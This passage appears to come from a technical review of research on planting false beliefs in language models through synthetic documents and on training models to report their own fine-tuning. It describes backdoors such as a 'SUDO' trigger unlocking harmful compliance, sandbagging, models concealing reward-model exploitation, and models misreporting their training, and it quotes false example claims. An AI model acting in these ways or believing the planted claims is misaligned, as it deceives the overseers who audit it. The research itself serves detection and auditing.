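The first sum rewards the model for predicting the warning, and the second rewards it for predicting the document given the warning. Neither penalizes it for believing the document. A model can do equally well on the second sum by learning that Sheeran won the gold medal, or by treating the medal as fictional and learning that documents with such warnings tend to feature it.

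Mayne and colleagues' explanation, as Penman summarizes it, is that during fine-tuning models are biased toward representing the claims as true. A solution that respects the warning exists, but it is unstable, and continued training eventually moves the model away from it. Penman suggests that length may also matter, because the document has many more tokens than the warning.

The position of the negation should matter too. In "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 meters", the negation is part of the claim, so a model has to predict "did not" to predict the sentence. With a separate warning, hundreds of tokens of the document still describe the victory as fact. The effect of the corrections is consistent with this, since a sentence about Lyles's gold medal gives the model a true statement to learn, while a general warning only retracts a false one.

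Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that prevented belief. They trained a model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that listed the false facts, identified them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the claims. A similar instruction at the top of a document weakened belief but did not prevent it in all the tests. The researchers suspect that, because of the instruction to pretend, training changed how the model plays a role and not how it usually answers.

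The apparent credibility of a document's sources made no clear difference to belief when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. In the earlier experiment where GPT-3 learned to favor TechNews over BusinessNews, other training documents confirmed what one outlet had reported, but here nothing else in the training data confirmed the warnings.

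### How researchers measure the depth of a belief

A model might endorse a planted claim when asked directly but abandon it under slight pressure. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure *belief depth*, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

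Researchers planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four groups by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its pretraining data ends, so they contradicted nothing it had learned. Others were false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors (such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air), or blatant falsehoods.

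To test use, the researchers avoided asking about the fact itself. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. If *F* answers fitted the false claim and *T* fitted the truth, the belief rate was

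$$\frac{F}{F+T},$$

with ambiguous answers left out. Models trained by SDF usually applied the planted fact, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. Models that had the claim only in a persuasive prompt did so too, so this test can't distinguish a learned belief from obedience to the prompt.

The researchers challenged both the prompted models and the models trained by SDF in three tests. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the planted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained by SDF mostly kept it. Some of the SDF models tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the planted documents.

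Longer reasoning hardly changed belief in the claims either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of them, had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions and question whether its knowledge was reliable. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it recalled that baking at 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues caution that developers may not have trained current models to use their reasoning in this way.

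For the internal test, the researchers trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the planted claims. The probe generally classified the planted version as true and the real version as false. It gave a similar result for prompted models, so the researchers designed a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any single direction in its activations that could separate false statements from true ones, including on a subject left out of the probe's training. This probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

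A model can therefore represent a planted fact differently from ordinary knowledge, at least when the fact is implausible. But this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model doubts the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on a feature for how normal a text seemed, and they suggest that this was because the synthetic documents contained many expressions of surprise.

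### Telling models about synthetic document fine-tuning

Information about SDF might make a model less likely to believe planted claims. Slocum and colleagues tested this with a post about the technique by Anthropic researchers, after removing references to the facts used in the test. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before planting the false claims. For another set, they planted the claims first and put the whole post in the system prompt during testing. Neither method reduced belief in the claims.

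This is not very surprising, because the post explains that developers can plant false facts but doesn't identify which ones they planted in this model. Reading it therefore doesn't teach the model to tell which of its beliefs are false. The statement that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false was more specific, because it accurately described the model's own training. Belief in the planted claim still fell only slightly, so the models evidently did not connect the statement to that claim.

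Some fine-tuned models denied that they could have learned about the planted events. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the knowledge cutoff, the original model refused to answer about half the time, on the grounds that the event was too recent. The fine-tuned models still did so about 20% of the time, although each had just trained on 40,000 documents about the event. These refusals misreported what the models had been trained on. The behavior presumably carried over from earlier training, when such refusals would usually have been correct.

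### What models report about the mark

None of the belief tests shows whether a model remembers the warning. A model can answer that Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters whether or not it could also report that its documents called the story false. Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the documents with warnings were trustworthy, and the models easily recognized that they were not. But the models could read the warning when they answered, so this tested their comprehension of it rather than their memory.

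Training on planted documents may make them look more genuine to the model. The researchers showed the original Llama model 40 planted documents that carried no warnings, and it rated most as obviously machine-written. Models that had trained on a planted claim rated the same kind of document as more realistic, and for two of the more plausible claims they rated the planted documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model that judges a document's origins by its general impression of the content could therefore become less accurate after training on the document.

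Penman measured something closer to a report. He trained Qwen3-8B on documents about Sheeran, an invented dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists, and 50 other invented people and things. He then counted how often the model's answers treated the claims as false, with these results in percent:

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents without warnings | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
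| Documents with warnings | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Goggles, "planted by Redwood" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |

When the training documents carried warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time on average, no more than it did without them. This measures what the model stated about Sheeran or the dentist, not about the documents. Penman did not measure whether models trained on the warnings could report that a warning had been there. Slocum and colleagues' tests of their models with warnings also measured belief in the claim. These experiments do not show whether a model that believes the claim can state that its training documents called it false.

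A direct test would need two copies of a model, one trained on the *Courier* article with the warning and one on the article alone. The researcher would ask both whether their training text presented the collapse as real or invented. If both answered "real" equally often, the warning would have left nothing the model could report. If the copy trained with the warning answered "invented" more often but still sent the ambulance on its detour, it would have remembered the warning without acting on it. The researcher would also want several differently worded warnings, since a model could easily memorize a single sentence repeated in thousands of documents and recite it without connecting it to Quellmouth.

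### A provenance that no document mentioned

The last two rows of the table come from Penman's proposed remedy, called Goggles, which puts the label into the training process instead of the text. When a model trains on a document, the procedure computes a gradient *g*, a list of the directions in which to adjust the adapter's weights. Goggles is a set of small networks that read the activations and gradients at each part of the adapter and compute a correction *r*. The update then uses

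$$g + r$$

in place of *g*. The networks are active only during training, and the finished adapter works like any other.

Penman trained the networks using a copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher's prompt contained a planted claim and a statement that the claim was fictional, and it answered questions accordingly. A second copy trained on the documents through Goggles, with no such statement. Penman adjusted the networks until the second copy's answers resembled the teacher's, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed close to those of the original model. The training material covered about 4,000 invented subjects, and the tests used subjects that Goggles had not processed. The model does not learn the label if the later training uses a lower learning rate than the one Goggles was trained with.

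In the "Redwood" version, the teacher's prompt stated that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had inserted the documents to test whether a model would absorb false claims. Models trained with this version named Redwood as the source in 79% of the answers that treated the dentist as fictional. They named it in 10% of the answers that treated the Sheeran claim as fictional, but fewer of the Sheeran questions mentioned the claim. The models almost always named Redwood when asked whether a planted claim was real, and never when the question was neutral.

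These answers reflect what Goggles taught the model to associate with planted material. The training documents didn't mention Redwood, and Redwood had not planted them. The Sheeran documents came from Mayne and colleagues, and Penman did the training. The answers look like successful attribution because the model mentions unprompted that someone planted the material, names an organization, and does so only when it is relevant. If Penman had named another organization in the teacher's prompt, the same documents would presumably have produced a different and equally confident answer.

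The experiment still shows that a model can retain both a planted claim and a statement about its origin, and produce both when asked. Ordinary fine-tuning on documents with warnings apparently doesn't link the two, or links them too weakly to affect most answers.

### Internal signs of falsity

A model might register that a planted fact is false without stating it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for such signs in Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens. This technique estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network would make likelier in the final output. For an activation *h* at layer *l*, it computes

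$$\text{word scores} = U\,\text{norm}(J_l h),$$

where *J*ₗ is a matrix that translates the layer's activations into those of the last layer, and *U* converts the result into a score for each word. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words came from a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken".

They put a fact in the system prompt and took this count just after the model read it, averaging over 13 middle layers. They compared the original model with models that were each trained on about 10,000 documents supporting one false fact.

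| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained by SDF | The false fact planted in this model | 0.006 |
| Trained by SDF | False facts planted in other models | 0.324 |

A model showed as little sign of falsity for its own planted fact as the original model did for true facts. The third and fourth rows are well matched because their facts came from the same source and differed in whether the model had trained on them. The model still flagged falsehoods planted in other models, so SDF had not simply disabled its ability to flag them.

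It may have weakened that ability, though, because 0.324 is about 40% below the original model's count. In another test that supports this, Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability of each answer. For invented names that appeared in no training data, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, while 25 models trained by SDF averaged 34.3%. Confidence that real things were real stayed about the same. A researcher who asks such a model whether Dunmarrow is a real town should therefore expect more mistaken yeses than before training, even though no planted document mentioned Dunmarrow.

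The lens experiment shows that training on planted documents is enough to remove the most obvious sign that something is wrong. But the lens can detect only what its word list covers, so a low count doesn't rule out other traces. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe found differences for many planted facts, although in another model. The documents in the lens experiment contained no warnings, so the result doesn't show whether a warning would have left an internal sign.

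In their main experiment, Sutradhar and Roger tried to make Qwen3-8B treat any false fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. When the original model went along with such a fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. The researchers fine-tuned it on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in a tagged prompt. The resulting model often used new facts without mentioning the prompt. They then trained it further, rewarding it for acting on the fact and penalizing any mention of the source. They warn that this could teach a model to stop naming the source without making it believe the fact any more firmly.

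These models also added sources that were not in the prompt. One, based on Llama 3.1 8B, received the false statement that part of the East Antarctic ice sheet had thickened by 47 meters. It attributed the finding to a research consortium and a team leader, "Dr. Helena Vasquez-Marsh". The claim was not in its training documents, so it can't have remembered the doctor from them.

A model trained on the *Courier* article doesn't have the article in its prompt to cite as a source. It could give the date of the collapse, defend the story against objections and name an engineer who investigated it, without indicating that the story came from a planted document or that the document carried a warning.

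## Training a model to report what fine-tuning did to it

Most of the models described so far were not trained to report on their own fine-tuning. When such a model fails to describe a behavior, it may have retained nothing it could report, or it may never have learned to put what it retained into words. Training can help, as it did for the model that learned from thousands of correct answers to name the training stage in which it had seen renamed people. But training a model to report a single planted behavior would be useless, because the model could memorize the answer. Researchers need many fine-tuned models, each with a different known answer, so that they can train on some and test on the rest.

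### Hidden topics and unstated headlines

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 4,760 copies of a model. Each copy learned to bring up its own topic, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. For example, when asked whether language models are smart, one copy compared them to NBA stars if the message began with the right code and gave an ordinary answer otherwise. The researchers then trained a second adapter, shared by 4,660 of the copies, so that each would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

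They tested the shared adapter on the other 100 copies, without the code in the question. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. Without the adapter, the same copies averaged 1.21 and 1.12. The adapter worked nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training.

Their second experiment comes closer to having a model report its training contents. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 stories for each of 8,860 invented headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and spread the headline's content across each story without stating it in any one sentence. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set of stories, then trained a shared adapter to make the copies state their headlines. On 100 unfamiliar headlines, the average grades were 4.22 and 4.56. Repeating the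 same guess could not score well on 100 different headlines, so the answers must have depended on the planted stories.

No copy had trained on its headline itself. The headline summarized what the copy's training stories had in common, and the test didn't cover differences between the stories. Every copy had a headline to report, so the test couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. An outsider could also get a fair idea of the headline by having the fine-tuned model write a news story and asking another model to summarize it. This worked less well than the adapter because the stories contained extra details that sometimes ended up in the guess.

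Neither adapter worked on the other's models. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. When the researchers trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They suggest that a model can identify its hidden behavior by activating it, whereas finding the trigger requires working backwards from whatever detects the code.

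### One adapter for hundreds of fine-tunes

*Introspection Adapters* tries to make such reports more general by using larger models and a wider range of behaviors. The researchers first planted known behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Their full collection has 682 training models in eight categories. Some models mention tidal pools in any context, some play down fire risks, some introduce errors only when asked to fix spelling, and some answer certain questions correctly only when given a password.

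For most categories, the team made the training examples with a hidden instruction and kept only the replies that showed the behavior. To avoid accidental clues, the researchers rewrote replies that openly stated a rule. They also mixed in ordinary conversations and prompts with false triggers.

They paired each model with a description of its behavior in the first person, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". They then trained one adapter *A* on all the models together. At each step, they picked several models, attached each one's own adapter Δ*ᵢ* and the shared adapter *A* to the original model *M*, and asked a general question about unusual behavior. The training loss was

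$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where *x* is the question, *y* is the correct description and ⊕ means attaching an adapter. Only *A* changes during this training. The questions are much the same for every model, so *A* can lower the loss on all of them only by making the answer depend on Δ*ᵢ*.

An adapter trained this way often invents behaviors. To reduce this, the researchers added a stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They reserved a tenth of the behaviors, had the adapter describe them, and asked a language model to grade the descriptions from 1 to 10. A preferred answer *y*⁺ needed a grade of at least 7, and a rejected answer *y*⁻ had to be at least two points lower. Some pairs set the true description against one of an unrelated behavior. The standard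 DPO loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where *p*_ref comes from the adapter before this stage, *β* sets the strength and *σ* converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the adapter makes the accurate description likelier relative to the invented one. This stage improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior.

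### Familiar kinds of behavior and new ones

The adapters work well on new behaviors from the categories they were trained on. When the adapters were trained without the DPO stage, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so model size alone does not explain the increase.

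They do much worse on other kinds of behavior. In a separate experiment with the 14-billion-weight model, the researchers increased the number of training categories from one to seven, which raised accuracy on new behaviors in those categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On the AuditBench models, which have different behaviors and were also trained not to confess them, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving.

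The 70-billion-weight version was more useful on AuditBench, where an investigating language model questions each of the 56 models, makes ten guesses about that model's behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right. With the introspection adapter, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads a model's internal activations. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report a 58.0% success rate for a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text outside the chat format.

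These averages combine two quite different tasks, because half of the AuditBench models were trained on documents describing their behavior and half on example conversations. The text-continuation tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two groups of document-trained models, which differ in how the researchers suppressed confessions. All four groups are the same size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% for the conversation-trained models. An investigator that does well on AuditBench may therefore often be recovering descriptions from planted documents.

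The introspection adapter evidently does more than recover descriptions from training documents. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Only 28 models had trained on documents, so the 50 must include at least 22 of the 28 conversation-trained models. However, one correct description among many answers is an easy standard to meet. In a closer test of two conversation-trained models, an adapter without the DPO stage raised the share of correct descriptions from 0% to 22% for one and 26% for the other. About three-quarters of the answers were still wrong or uninformative.

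The researchers also tested the adapter on a model with many related behaviors. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Across 100 questions, the model reported exploiting 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, although this was the goal behind all 52. The adapter was trained to describe one behavior per model, so it had no training in identifying a purpose shared by several behaviors.

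### Behaviors that the model does not have

An adapter trained to describe hidden behaviors can also report behaviors the model doesn't have. *Introspection Adapters* acknowledges a high false-alarm rate and finds that the false reports tend to describe behaviors from the adapter's training set. The problem is especially bad when the researchers attach the adapter to the original model, which has none of the planted behaviors. Every model in the training set had a behavior to describe, so the adapter was never trained to answer that there was nothing to report.

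Such reports can be hard to use, as the results on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) show. The team tested two models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. With the adapter, these models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models with other behaviors.

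The difference between the groups is real but a weak signal. Its *d*-prime is about 0.56, a third of the value for the trained reports of learning stages. If one in ten models were sandbagging and models claimed to be sandbagging at these rates, fewer than one in five of those claims would be true. The 33.0% also comes from only two models. They might share some incidental feature with the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set, and the team had no harmless fine-tunes of the same model for comparison.

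The details of the reports were wrong too. A typical answer was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which fits the adapter's training examples but not the models under test. An investigator who believed this answer would look for a password that didn't exist. The grading counted any claim of sandbagging as correct.

Even the general tone of the reports depends on the training set. When the researchers added models with harmless behaviors to the training set, the average rate of correct descriptions of the AuditBench behaviors fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards harmless answers. Asking about a particular behavior may be more reliable, since an adapter trained partly on yes-or-no questions was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behavior.

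Kutsyk and Zieliński show more clearly how much the accuracy of these reports varies between behaviors. They used a released introspection adapter on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, asking each of 100 questions five times and counting a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behavior. The adapter scored 1.00 for a model that formats answers as a computer terminal session and for one that inserts French phrases into English answers. It scored 0.00 for a model that switches entirely to French and close to zero for one that phrases everything as a request for cooperation. For the last two models, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behavior.

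How a behavior was trained into the model also mattered. When Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the French-phrases behavior with a larger, more strongly scaled adapter on fewer layers, the introspection adapter's score fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Restoring the missing layers did not help. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was fine-tuned therefore can't tell in advance whether the introspection adapter will work on it.

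### An adapter made for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative is to train a new reporting adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They first pass up to 500 training prompts *P* and the same number of ordinary prompts *N* through the fine-tuned model and average the differences in its activations just before it begins to answer:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(P_i) - h(N_i)\right].$$

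The direction *v* should represent what the model has learned to do on its training prompts. The researchers then train the adapter to answer general questions about unusual behavior while adding a penalty of

$$\max\left(0,\ \eta - \cos(h, v)\right)$$

whenever the activations *h* point too little in that direction. Their target *η* was 0.2, which is only a slight alignment. With this penalty alone, a model that had learned to answer in French might simply answer the question in French. A second penalty therefore keeps the activations close to those typical of describing a behavior in plain English.

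These adapters had an average success rate of 0.66 across the eight settings, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter. Invented behaviors made up 29% of their answers, compared with 59% of the introspection adapter's. When independent raters checked the automatic grading, this reduction looked smaller, at a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Replacing *v* with a random direction produced no correct reports, so the content of the reports came from *v* and not from the questions.

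But the researchers calculate *v* from the fine-tuning data, so this method can't reveal the behavior of a model whose data are secret. Since anyone who can use it could also read the data, it would mainly be useful for revealing side effects. For example, after training on wrong trivia answers, one model reported a general tendency to say untrue things. The grading here also needs some caution, because the raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that the automatic judge had classified as this general.

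One of their tests separates reports of behavior from reports of training contents particularly well. The researchers saved a model at five points while it was learning to switch to French in response to a trigger, and made a reporting adapter for each. After 100 of 160 training steps, the model had barely learned the behavior, and at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report. After 120 steps, it had mostly learned the behavior, and the rate was above 50%. Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that the reports reflect the model's internal state and don't just repeat its data. The low rate at step 100 was appropriate for a report of behavior, but the model had already completed more than half of its training steps, which a report of training contents should have covered.

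### Side effects that nobody planted

In all the experiments above, the researchers chose the behavior, or at least knew which narrow habit had led to it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, wanted models to report unplanned changes, such as a customer-service model becoming more willing to help with fraud. They downloaded 213 adapters made by other people for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. To measure these changes, they gave the original and fine-tuned models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and scored how much each complied. They judged a model's report against the measured change in its score, whatever its training data contained.

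They also redesigned the reporting adapter. In a standard introspection adapter, a layer with original weights *W*₀ and input *x* outputs

$$W_0x + \Delta h + BAx,$$

where Δ*h* is what fine-tuning added and *BAx* is the reporting adapter's contribution. That contribution depends on *x* and not directly on Δ*h*. The new version processes the original output and the change separately:

$$W_0x + B\left[A_1\,\text{norm}(W_0x)\,;\ A_2\,\text{norm}(\Delta h)\right],$$

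where "norm" rescales each list of numbers and the semicolon joins the two results into one list. The reporting adapter can then respond directly to what fine-tuning changed.

Both versions learned to say whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, and by how much. Yoshida and colleagues compared them with a probe of the model's activations and with a baseline that always gives the most common answer from training. Each score below is an average of several accuracy measures across the two model families.

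| Test | Most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The last row is closest to an audit of an unknown model, and the results there are modest. For Qwen, the new adapter got the direction of the change right 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer. For Gemma, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%. The probe did about as well as the adapters overall, so the results don't show that the model has better access to the change than an outside classifier does. However, the adapters can describe a change in prose, and did so much better than the fine-tuned models could unaided.

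The researchers also checked that the answers depended on the fine-tuning. They took ten pairs of models in which one had become safer and the other riskier, asked both the same question, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying the outputs of certain late layers moved the receiving model's answer toward the other model's. The wording of the question can't explain this, because both models got the same wording.

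### Teaching a model to state its trigger

Goel and colleagues' adapters never recovered a secret code, but in *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to state their own triggers. They planted five backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. One made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". They trained each model on 10,000 examples, a tenth or a fifth of which contained the full trigger.

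After this training, the models could not name their triggers. A model that learns that A leads to B often can't say what leads to B. Shen and colleagues therefore added reversed examples, in which the model read a reply and had to produce the request that led to it, including the trigger. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 to 1. Even with the reversed examples, the scores did not exceed 0.008.

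In the reinforcement learning stage, the model read an explanation of backdoors and a request without the trigger, reasoned about what its own trigger might be, and made a guess. The researchers added the guess to ten requests and gave them to a frozen copy of the backdoored model. If *a* is the share of these requests that produced the bad behavior and *l* is a score that favors short guesses, the reward was

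$$R = \frac{a(1 + l)}{2}.$$

The reward does not compare the guess with the true trigger. Even so, the models' scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00, in most cases with a sudden jump early in training. The model with the lowest score had a trigger of one character repeated ten times. It answered with five repetitions, which were enough to activate the backdoor.

The models may have found these answers as much by trial and error as by memory. A model made about 8,000 guesses in training, eight for each of 100 requests over ten passes, and the reward showed which ones worked. Each model had only one trigger, so once it found the trigger, it could give the same answer to every question. The model with a coding backdoor also found ordinary phrases that produced insecure code, although nobody had planted them.

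However, blind search can't explain everything. One trigger was the words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", and its designers meant it to work only with all four in that order. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, sequences of four two-letter words, so 8,000 random guesses would almost certainly miss it. The model must have started with some tendency to produce those words, presumably from fine-tuning. Pretraining might also have contributed, because all five triggers come from published attacks. A useful control would be to give a clean copy of the model the same number of guesses, scored against the backdoored copy. If the clean copy found the trigger as quickly, the answer would not be evidence of memory.

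### Knowledge brought out, or a decoder added

*Introspection Adapters* argues that its adapters bring out an ability the models already have rather than teaching a new one. The adapter may instead be a decoder that has learned from hundreds of examples which internal traces go with which descriptions, while the fine-tuned model only supplies the traces. Singh and colleagues avoid fine-tuned models in their own tests of introspection because fine-tuning may add a mechanism for the particular task instead of revealing a general capacity.

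The main evidence that the models already had the ability is that very small adapters work. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer. A single steering vector, added at one layer, multiplied the rate of correct descriptions by 2.38. The vector is the same whichever behavior the model has, so it can't contain a list that matches traces to descriptions. If two fine-tuned models then give different correct answers, the difference must come from the models. But in the experiment on model size, the rate without an adapter was below 10%. If it was similar here, the steering vector produced correct descriptions less than a quarter of the time.

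Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained only a small random part of a model's weights, or of an adapter's, on examples that openly showed a behavior. Models that already had the behavior in hidden form picked it up sooner than models that did not. For example, one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Training 5% of the adapter's weights brought this behavior to 64% of the level reached with full training, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Training all the weights closed the gap. The study tested behaviors, not self-reports, but by analogy, success in training a model to report with a tiny adapter suggests that much of the ability was already there. Success with a full-size adapter would be weak evidence either way.

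*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that models with no reporting adapter, trained only to make choices, sometimes came to describe their preferences accurately. It estimated how much each internal component contributed to the choices and to the descriptions. The two patterns were more alike in models that gave accurate descriptions than in models that did not. Some link between a preference and its description can therefore form without training the model to report.

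The failures suggest that the adapter acts as a decoder. If an adapter only helped a model express what it knew, one trained on hidden topics should have helped at least a little with news headlines, but it hardly did. Changing the settings used to plant the French phrases also should have mattered less, since the task-specific adapter could still elicit a report of the behavior. A decoder that fits unfamiliar traces to the nearest description it has learned would also be expected to invent passwords.

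Both accounts seem partly right. The small adapters show that some of the information is already available in a form the model can express, and the copied activations show that the reports depend on it. The larger adapters probably also learn which descriptions are likely, which would help with familiar behaviors but produce misleading reports on unfamiliar ones. This second effect is more worrying for an investigator, because a fluent report of a familiar behavior looks the same whether it comes from the model under test or from the adapter's training set.

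*Introspection Adapters* does not claim that its method produces introspection in the sense used by Binder and colleagues, who require a model to report facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. As with the risk-seeking models, that is hard to show when anyone could infer the behavior from the fine-tuning data. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, argue that in their own setup any information about a change in weights is privileged by construction. This seems too strong when an outsider can learn about the change by asking the model for a news story and summarizing the result.

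These methods train models to report their behaviors, and seldom the documents they were trained on. *Introspection Adapters* tested its adapter on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. An analysis of the adapter's answers identified the missing refusals in 57.8% of attempts, but the answers never mentioned the cipher. The cipher's name had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models were not trained to produce. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that even correct reports often included an invented trigger, such as a user's greeting in Spanish.

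Goel and colleagues' method could in principle produce reports about documents if the training labels described documents. Researchers could fine-tune thousands of copies of a model on different invented articles, then train a shared adapter to make each copy name the newspaper, date and event in its article. Some copies would need to be trained on other material, with "no such article" as the correct answer. Researchers could then test whether a copy with the adapter names the *Quellmouth Courier* if it was trained on that newspaper's article, and does not name it otherwise.

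## How far the results carry over to ordinary training data

The user with the old newspaper column is asking about one text among the billions that a model may have processed in pretraining. Most of the models described so far trained on invented material at the end of their training, in large amounts and with little else mixed in, so they might report that material far more accurately than they could report the column.

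### How planted documents differ from ordinary text

Planted documents usually make up most or all of the fine-tuning data. Slocum and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents for each claim, or about 20 million tokens, which would be less than a millionth of a pretraining set of 22 trillion tokens. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested whether this share matters apart from the number of copies. They pretrained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on web text, with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted at random. For the same number of copies, an 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than one trained on 100 billion.

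Planted claims are also repeated far more often. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, generated about 15,000 documents for each key fact, while a column from a local newspaper may appear only once in the pretraining data.

Planted material also has the advantage of being recent. In some of their smaller models, Wei and colleagues inserted the extra text during only one quarter of pretraining. The finished model had not memorized the text when they used the first quarter, but when they used the last, it had memorized more than a model that received the same text throughout. Fine-tuning happens even later, and the experiments with renamed people showed that further training can erase the signal for individual training questions.

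The last two differences are the planted documents' narrow subject and their uniform style, which arises because a single language model usually writes them all. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to vary the style. Its documents about a favorite animal imitate five kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles and forum posts, and mention the animal at different points. A filter discarded any that contained made-up survey statistics. But each model's 8,000 or so documents still all mentioned the same animal.

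All five differences should make planted material easier to report, but fine-tuning can also cause false alarms that pretraining might not. Sutradhar and Roger's models were more likely to accept unrelated invented names as real after SDF. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this effect to the usual practice of applying SDF to a finished assistant. The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, which rose to 53% after SDF on documents about other subjects. The figure was only 18% when the researchers trained the adapter on the raw text predictor and then attached it to the finished assistant, which is closer to planting the documents late in pretraining.

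### A trace of the subject on unrelated text

The narrow subject has an effect that researchers can measure without asking the model anything. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens *j*, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

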